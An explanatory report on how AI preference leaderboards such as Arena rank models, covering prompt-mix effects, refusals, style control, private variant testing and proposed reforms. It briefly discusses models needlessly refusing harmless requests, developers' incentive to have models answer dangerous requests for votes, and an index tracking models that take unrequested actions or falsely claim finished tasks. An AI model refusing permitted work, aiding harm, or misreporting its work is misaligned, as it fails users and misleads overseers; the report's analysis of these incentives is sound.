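Any refusals the models make now have already lowered their published scores. The table shows how much an additional difference in refusal rates would lower a score, so applying it to today's leaders requires measuring how often each one refuses recent leaderboard prompts.

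### Predict a leaderboard for any mix

The calculations so far need a win rate for each category, but narrow categories rarely have enough votes to provide one. Prompt-to-Leaderboard estimates the missing win rates by learning from similar prompts.

Frick and colleagues took a language model that could already follow instructions and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a score for every AI model on the leaderboard. They then trained the network on the prompts and votes from past battles. For each battle, the two models' predicted scores gave a probability for the actual vote, and training adjusted the network to raise those probabilities. The result is a Bradley-Terry fit whose scores change with the prompt.

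The training data contained up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 models. Frick and colleagues built versions of the network with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The network makes its predictions from the prompt alone, so the models' answers can't influence how it treats that prompt.

One version also learns from "both are bad" votes. It adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero, and the lower two real models score relative to it, the more likely voters are to reject both. The scores then indicate roughly how often a model meets voters' minimum standard. On arithmetic, the estimates were 23.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 90.4% for o1-mini. On horror stories, they were 81.0% and 77.1%.

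An analyst can use the network to recompute the ranking for any mix:

1. Collect a sample of prompts with the desired mix.
2. Predict every model's score on each prompt.
3. Turn the scores into win rates for each pair of models, and average them over the prompts.
4. Fit one Bradley-Terry score per model to the averages.

Recalculating the ranking for a different prompt mix requires no new answers or votes. If the predictions were exactly right, the result would match a ranking from unlimited votes on that mix. An analyst could, for example, see how the ranking changes as the share of refusal-prone prompts rises from 2% to 10%.

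#### How accurate are the predictions?

The first test used 41,507 held-out votes on 34 models. A single ranking reduced log loss compared with giving every outcome the same probability, and the best version of the network reduced it further, by several times as much.

This probably exaggerates how well the network predicts winners. All the reported losses are well above 0.693, the loss from predicting 50% on every decisive vote, so the test must have included ties. Some of the improvement may come from recognizing prompts on which voters often declare a tie or reject both answers, which doesn't help rank the models.

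A live test in January 2025 is more convincing. Frick and colleagues entered four versions in Arena as routers, which send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. The largest version sent 31% of math prompts to o1 but 2% of creative ones. Over 8,616 battles, all four versions scored higher than the best single model available to them, Gemini-exp-1206, and the top version finished 25 points ahead of it.

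If the models ranked in the same order on every prompt, a router could at best equal the top model, so the result is good evidence that the order changes with the prompt. The 25-point margin is less certain because it comes from the best of four versions. That version was one of the smaller ones, and Frick and colleagues say its unexpectedly high score could be due to chance.

The advantage almost vanished on LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with known answers. The largest version scored 59.3, compared with 59.2 for the best single model.

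Frick and colleagues also checked whether the network could reproduce rankings for whole categories. Averaged over 100 to 250 prompts, its predictions matched the category's held-out ranking about as closely as a ranking fitted directly to the category's training votes. The remaining difference in predicted win rates was about 2.5 percentage points for Chinese prompts and 1.5 for math, or roughly 17 and 10 Elo points between evenly matched models. Part of that difference is noise in the held-out votes, but it is still too large to settle the order of models a few Elo points apart.

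#### What it can't do

The network can't score a model that wasn't in its training data, so adding a new model requires collecting votes for it and retraining the network. The network's predictions for unusual prompts depend on how well patterns from other prompts carry over. The published win rates by category also have no margins of error, so the precision of the 26% break-even share for o1-mini is unknown.

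A more basic limit is that the network learns whatever voters reward. If a model loses votes on drug-dose questions because it refuses them, the network will predict low scores for it on those questions. The network's predictions can be used to estimate how far such prompts move the ranking, but not to decide whether those prompts should count.

### How the mix has drifted

Arena's prompt mix has changed considerably. English made up 77% of conversations in the data up to January 2024 and slightly more than half in mid-2025, according to LMArena (2025). Coding accounted for 19% of the 1.5 million votes that Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024, and for about 26% of prompts in 2025.

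The mid-2025 figures accompanied a public release of 140,000 conversations. LMArena compared prompts from before and after 27 May 2025, when it launched a new version of the site. The shares of hard prompts and coding rose, while those of math, creative writing and instruction following fell.

LMArena attributes most of the fall in instruction following to the change of labelling model described earlier. To measure drift properly, an analyst has to label the old and new prompts with the same classifier.

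The approximation from the start of this section shows how much drift could matter. If a model's lead is 50 points larger on coding than elsewhere, a rise in coding from 19% to 26% of prompts adds about 3.5 points to its overall lead. If its lead is 50 points larger in English than in other languages, a fall of about 25 percentage points in the share of English prompts reduces its overall lead by about 12 points. The change in languages may therefore have affected some models' leads more than the change in topics did.

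Because the prompt mix drifts, models have also been judged on different mixes. A model that left the site in 2023 has votes from a period when most prompts were in English, but a model released in 2026 has none from that period. The pooled fit compares the two through chains of other models, as if the mix had been constant.

Reweighting the votes can correct for this. Each vote's weight is its category's target share divided by the category's actual share in that period. To restore coding from 26% to 19%, each coding vote would get a weight of 0.73 and every other vote 1.09. If two models swap places after reweighting, the drift in coding explains their order. Otherwise, the cause is something else, such as the language mix or voters' changing tastes.

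Outsiders can do this only for the votes that Arena releases, which are a fraction of the total. For the rest, they can use Arena's published dataset of past scores by category and date, which is enough to estimate break-even shares for any two models.

### How few votes can change the top place

Some leads are so small that almost any change in the votes can reverse them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

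1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models.
3. Drop the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the scores and check whether the order has changed.

The last step makes every reported reversal certain. But the estimates in step 2 are approximate, so a smaller set of votes might sometimes be enough to reverse the ranking.

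| Data | Who judged | Votes or games dropped | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |
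| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. Both votes were upsets, in which the version that moved up had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because they differ most from what the scores predict.

The result mainly shows that the two versions were almost exactly level. Suppose a model has 5,000 decisive votes, mostly against close rivals. Dropping one loss to an opponent it should have beaten 95% of the time raises its score by about 0.13 points. Dropping two such votes could reverse a lead of about a quarter of a point, but reversing a 7-point lead like the one at the top of Arena would take about 50. Huang and colleagues also chose the most damaging votes on purpose, whereas dropping two at random would almost never change the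 leader.

The basketball result suggests that this fragility isn't specific to votes on AI models. MT-bench was much more stable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But it included only six models, and wide gaps between them would also make the ranking stable.

The prompt mix can easily change the order of models this close. SQL prompts, at only 0.6% of the total, would supply about 345 of the 57,477 votes. If the two versions of GPT-4 differed even slightly on SQL, including or excluding those prompts could change which one ranked first.

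## Work out what the ranking rewards developers for

A developer that wants a higher rank has to choose which answers to improve. If a prompt category supplies a share q of a model's decisive votes, then:

rise in overall win rate = q × rise in win rate in the category

When a model wins about half its comparisons, each additional percentage point of overall win rate adds about 7 Elo points. The most attractive change for a developer is the one that adds the most points per dollar.

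### Fewer refusals or better code?

Suppose a model performs as well as its rivals, except that it refuses 2% of the prompts they answer and wins 10% of the battles on those prompts. Its developer is considering three changes.

| Change | Share of decisive votes affected | Win rate on those votes | Rise in overall win rate | Gain in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer the refused prompts | 2% | 10% → 50% | 0.80 points | 6 |
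| Write better code | 26% | 50% → 53% | 0.78 points | 5 |
| Become far better at SQL | 0.6% | 50% → 80% | 0.18 points | 1 |

Ending the refusals earns about as much as a 3-point rise on coding, or a gain of 21 Elo points on every kind of coding prompt. A huge improvement in SQL earns almost nothing because few people ask about it. With the milder refusal penalty that Movva and colleagues found, ending the refusals would earn only 2 points.

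The effort required is less certain, but a model's willingness to answer is probably easier to change than its coding skill. Movva and colleagues greatly changed how a reward model scored unsafe answers by reversing 1,000 votes. But once a model answers everything, its developer can gain nothing more by reducing refusals, while its code can keep getting better.

Developers have the same incentive to answer a prompt whether a rival answers or refuses it. If a tie counts as half a win, answering instead of refusing raises the expected result by 40 percentage points in both cases, from 10% to 50% when the rival answers and from 50% to 90% when the rival refuses. If every developer stops refusing, the ranking ends up where it started. Competition over code also leaves the ranking unchanged, but it gives users better code, while competition over requests for help in hurting someone produces models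 that all give that help.

### Effort moves to what the votes measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They give the example of paying teachers according to test scores, which may lead them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

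A small example shows the mechanism. Let x be effort on a measured task, y be effort on an unmeasured one, and the cost of both be:

cost = ½x² + ½y² + ½xy

The last term makes the tasks compete, since effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. The employee earns r per unit of x and values each unit of y at 1 for other reasons, such as professional pride. The employee does best by raising each effort until the added burden of one more unit equals its benefit.

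| Reward for the measured task | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Effort on the unmeasured task disappears even though nobody has cut the reward for it. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better with a weak incentive, or none, when an important task is hard to measure. This result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both.

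Votes measure what a user notices and likes. They mostly miss errors that the user can't detect and harm to other people. Some work on a model wins votes and also reduces the problems that votes miss, as when better reasoning improves the code and leaves fewer hidden errors. In the example, the conflict between these goals is over the developer's time. Refusals of dangerous requests are a harder case because the answer that wins the vote is also the one that does the harm.

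### What happens when developers maximise Elo

*Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers who care only about their rating. Each simulated model has a level of competence in each of several skills, and each prompt gives those skills different weights. A model's advantage on a prompt is the weighted sum of its leads in each skill. In each round, a new model joins only if it takes first place.

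Over 32 runs, the models steadily specialised in whichever skill the starting prompts happened to over-represent, for the same reason as in the coding and SQL example. If the average prompt is 50% skill 1, 30% skill 2 and 20% skill 3, a one-unit improvement in each skill produces a gain of 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2 respectively, so improving skill 1 always helps most.

In a second version, each round also added whichever of 64 candidate prompts separated the existing models most widely. Benchmark designers choose prompts in a similar way, because a prompt on which all models do equally well doesn't help to rank them. Adding these prompts made the specialisation worse, because the models already differed most in skill 1, so the new prompts also tested skill 1.

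The simulation probably exaggerates the effect. Its payoffs grow linearly, so improving skill 1 never becomes less rewarding. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 50-point improvement raises a 50% win rate by 7 percentage points but a 90% win rate by only 2, so developers would eventually gain more by improving other skills.

Liu and colleagues also tested real answers from 17 models to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult Arena prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. With 250 copies added, the model fell from first place to well down the Elo ranking, although no answer had changed.

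### Ratings that ignore duplicates

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the average over prompts with the equilibrium of a game between three players:

- The **king** picks a model and scores up to +1 when the judge prefers its answer, and down to −1 when the judge prefers the rebel's.
- The **rebel** picks a model and gets the opposite score, but always gets −1 for picking the same model as the king.
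- The **prompt player** picks a prompt and scores more the further apart it puts the two answers.

Each player can choose at random, with any probabilities. At an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own probabilities. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by always picking that model instead, so zero is the best possible rating and weaker models have negative ratings.

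Copying a prompt gives the prompt player no new option, so it need not change the result. But the game has many equilibria, and copies can still affect the result if the rule for choosing an equilibrium counts each copy separately. Suppose the rule starts from equal probabilities. With two prompts, A and B, each gets 50%. If someone adds two copies of B, then B and its copies get 75% in total. Liu and colleagues use a measure of variety that treats identical prompts as one, which keeps B's total at 50%.

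With this rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even after 500 added copies. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but the ranking changed gradually when the researchers made the copies slightly different. In the simulation, developers who maximised this rating improved at several skills in turn. Liu and colleagues warn that a judge may favour its own answers, so Gemini's first place is weak evidence of its quality, but the test of copied prompts doesn't depend on its quality.

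The method is hard to use on a preference leaderboard because it needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, and most of its prompts appear in only one battle. The method also ignores how many people make the same request. If a thousand people ask for help with the same tax form, that may be a good reason for the request to count more.

The third problem is that equilibrium ratings could give refusal-prone prompts more weight than an average does. The prompt player earns the most from prompts that separate strong models, and a prompt that one strong model refuses and another answers separates them sharply. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

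### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a high Arena score. The score belonged to a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Particle.news' *Meta Faces Backlash Over Use of Experimental AI Model for Benchmark Testing* gives the score as 1,417, and Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the public version. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on Arena.

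Within days, Arena said in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to revise its rules. The public version ranked below older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*).

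Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", but that the released version had no such tuning. He called many such benchmarks easy to game and said that Meta would rely mainly on how people use its products.

Zuckerberg had an interest in playing down a leaderboard on which Meta's public model had done badly. Still, his remark is direct testimony about how easy the tuning was from a developer that had done it, and the gap between the two versions supports it. Tuning for votes took little effort, and Meta didn't choose to release the resulting model.

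### Private tests and unequal data

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader criticism, using combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and that they began after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. Arena published a reply that disputes most of their findings.

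**Private testing.** Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all before the Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants, publish the best and keep the other scores private.

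Picking the best of several scores favours lucky ones. The table shows how much luck adds to the best score when all the variants are equally good, assuming every vote picks a winner and the opponents are equally strong and have known scores.

| Private variants | Boost with 1,000 votes each | Boost with 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

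Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. In one place, 10 variants add about 100 points, and in another, 20 variants add about 50. Arena correctly objects that the simulation uses an arbitrary spread between variants, and that this spread determines the size of the boost. A boost of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. Arena estimates a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the table, and adds that the boost shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

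That holds for luck, but real variants also differ in true score. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 10 would be about 47 points above the average variant, and about 45 of those points would remain after any number of new votes. Arena regards this as a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but the model found this way is the best only for Arena's voters and prompt mix. If the variants differed in how often they refuse, private testing would tend to select a permissive one, even if nobody at the company intended it.

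In a small live experiment, Singh and colleagues also entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena answers that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is indeed only about one standard error. But the criticism is that a developer can publish whichever score chance made higher, and overlapping intervals don't prevent that. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about two standard errors.

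**Who gets to test.** Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy for favoured developers. Arena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised in that reply to say explicitly in future that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that its rules had not been entirely clear.

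**Access to data.** Developers who serve their own models see every prompt Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena says the figure for open models is 40.9%. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about which models count as open. Arena confirms that it shows the best models more often, and says the aim is to give users a better experience.

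Past prompts are useful because many are repeated. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from 197,217 conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models cut the total by 20%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

**Training on Arena data.** To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training set. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

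| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain, which is about 205 Elo points. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, although the prompts do come from Arena. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned the quirks of one test. But MMLU is multiple-choice and wouldn't detect better conversation, so the Arena data may also have taught the model something users value. Testing the model on chat prompts from a different site would help distinguish overfitting from real improvement.

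Developers can now also pay to learn where their models lose. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in September 2025 Arena began selling detailed analyses of models' performance, based on its users' feedback. These analyses make it easier for developers to find weak categories, whether they want a better product or a better rank.

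### Which rules have changed

Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires a developer that previews a model on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the public release will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. This rule directly addresses the Llama 4 case. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days, and Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, when Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

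Scores from private tests now carry a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. Arena had said in its reply that it would apply the label only after more than 10 parallel tests and remove it after 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify a number of votes.

Arena has not adopted two of the main recommendations from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Under its current policy, Arena still lets developers test several variants "subject to our system's constraints" and withdraw them during testing, and it reports the results to the developer privately. It also gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. The new rules remove most of the reward for luck, but a developer can still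 search for the variant that voters like best.

### Have developers loosened refusals to gain rank?

The incentive exists, but none of this evidence shows that any developer has acted on it. Singh and colleagues studied private testing and data, and didn't measure refusals. The complaints about Llama 4 concerned its style.

A fall in refusal rates wouldn't be proof either, because developers have a good reason to reduce refusals regardless of rank. A model that stops declining harmless requests, which were common in Pasch's data, serves its users better and deserves the votes it gains.

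A developer that is correcting needless refusals should reduce them on harmless prompts and keep refusing dangerous ones. If its models also refuse fewer dangerous prompts, votes may be the reason, though the developer may simply have changed its mind about what is dangerous. The evidence that votes are the reason would be much stronger if the developer repeatedly published the private variant that refused dangerous requests least, and that variant had no other advantage. Outsiders can't check this without the private results, but they can count refusals in the Llama 4 battles that Arena released and send the same prompts to the public version.

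A developer can also reduce its model's refusals unintentionally. Training on Arena votes teaches a model to give the answers voters prefer, which can include unsafe ones, as Movva and colleagues found with their reward model. Investigators should therefore ask how a developer filtered its training data as well as what it intended.

### Pressures in the other direction

Developers care about more than rank. A model that helps someone commit a crime can lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. The votes don't reflect these consequences, which can easily outweigh 6 Elo points. They mainly follow serious, traceable harm, so they restrain developers less when the harm is small or hard to connect to an answer.

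Published safety tests give developers a competing incentive. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in realistic scenarios with conflicting instructions and escalating pressure, and published the results as a leaderboard. Most models had consistent weaknesses. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, which the paper takes as evidence of a single underlying quality.

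A safety ranking can also distort developers' effort. A developer could climb a ranking based on harmful requests by making its model refuse almost everything, but that model would lose votes in a preference ranking. To do well on both rankings, a developer has to teach its model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is what users and the public need.

Arena itself added a ranking of this sort in October 2026, the Arena Alignment Index. IT之家 reports that it focuses on three faults: taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the preliminary results, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena says it created the index because fixed tests stop working once models can recognise them.

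The index rewards developers for avoiding some faults that users may not notice when they vote, such as an invented source or an unfinished task. But none of the three faults involves complying with a dangerous request, so a model could do well on the index and still gain votes by answering requests it ought to refuse.

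## Choose what to do with a category that measures something else

An operator who finds that a category measures a second trait can leave the category in the ranking, exclude it, reweight it to a declared share, adjust for the trait statistically, or publish separate scores. The table applies these options to the earlier example, in which model A won 55% of 3,000 ordinary battles against model B and 30% of 300 refusal-prone ones. The adjusted figure also assumes that A refused half of the refusal-prone prompts and B refused none.

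| Option | A's lead in Elo points | What it assumes | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the category in | 19 | The site's users send the right mix of prompts | B, compared with exclusion |
| Exclude it | 35 | Refusal-prone prompts don't measure helpfulness | A |
| Reweight it to 5% of votes | 26 | The operator can justify 5% | A at low shares, B above 20% |
| Adjust for refusals | 33 | Refusing is separate from the quality of an answer | A |
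| Publish separate scores | 35 and −147 | Readers know which prompts matter to them | Neither |

The first three options differ only in the category's share of the votes. Leaving the category in keeps the share that users send, here 9%, and excluding it sets the share to zero. Declaring a mix means the operator has to choose a share and defend it. At a 20% share, the models tie, and at 30%, B leads by 17 points.

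No category has a naturally correct share of prompts. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts on SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's rival leaderboard, compared with about 26% on Arena in 2025. Some of that gap comes from different labelling rules, but a difference of that size could still change a model's overall lead by several points.

A declared mix at least stops drift in users' prompts from changing the ranking, but the ranking becomes noisy when a category's target share is far above its actual share. Giving refusal-prone prompts half the total weight would widen the margin of error on A's lead from 12 points to about 20, because their 300 votes would count as much as the other 3,000.

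Reporting a separate score for each category avoids having to choose each category's share of an overall score, but it requires enough votes in every category, or predictions from a system such as Prompt-to-Leaderboard. Readers who want one number still have to choose the shares themselves.

### How Arena adjusts for style

Statistical adjustment keeps all the votes and is meant to subtract the effect of one feature of the answers. Arena developed its version, called style control, after the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. The researchers suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers.

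LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of the answers and their numbers of headers, bold elements and lists.

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each γ (gamma) is the effect of that feature on the vote. For length, z starts as:

(length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

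Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalized the features so it could compare their effects.

The computer estimates the scores and the effects together. It can separate them because the length of a model's answers varies from one battle to the next. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the fit attributes those extra wins to length rather than to A's score.

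| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the strongest effect. If the normalized features are in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained about 43 Elo points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 56%. Adding length to the fit shrank the formatting effects by about half or more, probably because long answers also tend to have more lists and headers.

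The next table shows how the ranks of five models changed. Arena allowed tied ranks at the time.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose, so style explains part of the puzzle. LMSYS also reports that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but its overall rank didn't change and its hard-prompt rank only went from 4th to 3rd.

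The main weakness is that answer lengths were not randomly assigned. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length can understate the model's quality. LMSYS acknowledges this and planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

Arena has since used the same technique for other features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adjusted for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. In May 2026, Arena corrected for an advantage that the model on the left had in battles drawn from direct chats. This correction is the easiest to justify, because a model's answers don't determine which side of the screen it appears on.

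A single correction may not suit every category. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default there. For its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, Arena publishes data both with and without style control, so readers can see its effect.

### What SEAL Showdown adjusts for

Scale AI collects votes inside a chat application, which occasionally asks a user to compare the model they are already talking to with a second model. The model already in the conversation may have an advantage, so the formula includes a term for that. It also adjusts for differences between the answers in number of tokens, amount of formatting and loading time.

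Scale uses the plain difference in tokens instead of Arena's proportional one, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. Length mattered here too, with an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other winning only 20% of the time and one 2,000 tokens longer winning 67%. With all the controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

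The control for loading time is harder to justify. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that reasons for longer before answering may be both slower and better. With loading time as the only control, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh with extended thinking and from second to fourth without it. Some of the extra fall with extended thinking may be a penalty for better answers.

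### Can a leaderboard adjust for refusals?

The calculation is easy. LMSYS even mentions "common words associated with refusal" as a possible feature for style control. The formula would be:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) − γ(R_A − R_B)

Here R is 1 if a model refused and 0 if it answered, and γ is the penalty for refusing. In the example, suppose A won 15 of the 150 battles in which it refused and 75 of the other 150 refusal-prone battles. The adjusted lead is then 33 points. Dropping the 150 refusals gives exactly the same lead, because when there are only two models and only one refuses, those battles affect only the estimate of γ.

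The 33 points are harder to interpret than a length adjustment. When Arena controls for length, the adjusted score describes a model whose answers are as long as its rivals', and many votes come from battles where the lengths were roughly equal. But when A refuses to explain a drug dose, nobody sees the explanation it would have given, so the adjusted score uses A's results on prompts it answered instead. A refusal is a decision about what to tell the user, and the adjusted score describes models that never had to make that decision.

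The adjustment would also reward models for refusing questions they are bad at. Suppose a model wins 55% of battles on the easiest four-fifths of prompts and 20% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 48%, or 14 rating points behind its rivals. If it refused all the hard prompts, its users would be worse off, but its adjusted score would rise to about 35 rating points ahead of its rivals, as long as its refusals lost about as often as other models' refusals do.

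Using a single γ for all prompts would also be wrong if voters mind some refusals more than others, and Pasch's results on flagged prompts suggest they might.

The adjusted score is still useful for diagnosis. A leads B by 33 points after adjustment but by 19 in the pooled ranking, so A's refusals reduced its lead by about 14 points. An operator can publish that figure beside the ranking without using it to rank the models.

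For the ranking, it is better to split the refusal-prone prompts so that only needless refusals count. Suppose reviewers judge that 100 of the 300 prompts ask for help in harming someone, and suppose A won 15 of the battles on those prompts and 75 of the battles on the other 200. Excluding only the 100 harmful requests gives A a lead of 27 points. A's needless refusals still lower its score, and B gains nothing in the ranking by helping with harmful requests. The operator can publish the results on the harmful requests separately.

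### Arena's "Exclude Refusal" view

Arena has tried a cruder version of the adjustment, the "Exclude Refusal" view. In the example, it would drop the 150 refusals and also give A a lead of 33 points. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, Li, Chiang and colleagues list "refusal handling" among the categories Arena added before creative writing.

It is unclear how much the view changed the ranking or whether Arena still offers it. Arena's changelog, kept since July 2025, lists no change to the view, or removal of it, up to late October 2026. A revived version should exclude prompts based on the fixed panel's results or on likely harm, not on the answers.

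### Lotteries with a worst-case guarantee

Every option so far that produces a single ranking depends on a prompt mix. Khalaf and colleagues give up the ranking to protect against a wrong choice of mix. They start from the maximal lottery, the random choice of model described earlier. Its probabilities can shift sharply when the mix changes slightly.

Their replacement, the robust lottery, works in three steps:

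1. Divide the votes into groups, such as languages or prompt categories, and calculate the win rate of every pair of models in each group.
2. Decide how far the mix might move from the one in the data.
3. Find the probabilities that give the highest guaranteed win rate, meaning the win rate against the most dangerous opponent under the least favourable mix allowed.

The third step is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The guarantee can't exceed 50%, because the opponent could make the same pick.

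For A and B, the result depends on the second step. If up to 10 percentage points of the mix could move, refusal-prone prompts would make up at most 19% of votes, which is below the break-even share of 20%, so the lottery always picks A. The table shows the guarantees for the case where any mix is possible.

| Choice | Lowest win rate on ordinary prompts | Lowest on refusal-prone prompts | Guarantee |
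| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Always B | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| A 20% of the time, B 80% | 46% | 46% | 46% |

The robust lottery, in the last row, strongly favours B, the model that refuses less. A worst-case rule protects users from a model that fails badly on one kind of prompt, and refusals look like such failures. If the groups include requests for dangerous help, the rule gives those requests more weight than their 9% share. The equilibrium ratings described earlier could have the same effect. An operator therefore has to decide which prompts belong in the ranking before using a lottery.

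On public Arena votes divided into four groups by language, the ordinary maximal lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery that allowed any mix of the groups divided its picks among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. As Khalaf and colleagues allowed larger shifts in the mix, the win rate on held-out votes rose in the worst-served group and fell slightly in the best-served groups. The gap between results on the votes used for fitting and the held-out votes also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to 2.

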